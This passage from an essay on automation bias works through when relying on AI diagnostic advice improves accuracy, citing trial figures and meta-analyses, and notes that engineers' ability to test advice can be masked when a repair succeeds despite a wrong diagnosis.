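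The same calculation applies to Xu's results with lay people. If good advice adds g points of accuracy and bad advice removes l, the advice helps on average when the AI system is right more often than l/(g + l). That threshold is 21.1/(13.4 + 21.1), or 61%, for written explanations and 63% for predictions without any explanation. So although fluent explanations made the AI system's mistakes more harmful, they also made its correct answers more useful. At the system's actual accuracy of 83%, lay people gained 7.7 points with written explanations and 4.8 without. The thresholds assume that people would react the same way to a less accurate system, and the calculation again counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm about a mole.

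As systems improve, the case for following them gets stronger. A generalist who overrode MAI-DxO on the journal's hard cases would usually replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI systems did no better than the AI systems alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in recent meta-analyses clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one, though the benefit varied widely. A hospital that tried to prevent automation bias by discouraging doctors from using such systems could easily cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevented.

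The trials here tested clinicians and lay people, so their results may not carry over to an engineer reading a fault report or a physicist reading an agent's account of a strange signal. Engineers can often check a diagnosis by acting on it. If Palcuie had added servers as Claude advised, the diagnosis would probably have looked wrong within minutes. But a successful repair can hide a mistake, as it often did in LUCA. An engineer who saw a system recover after following wrong advice would have little reason to look for another cause.
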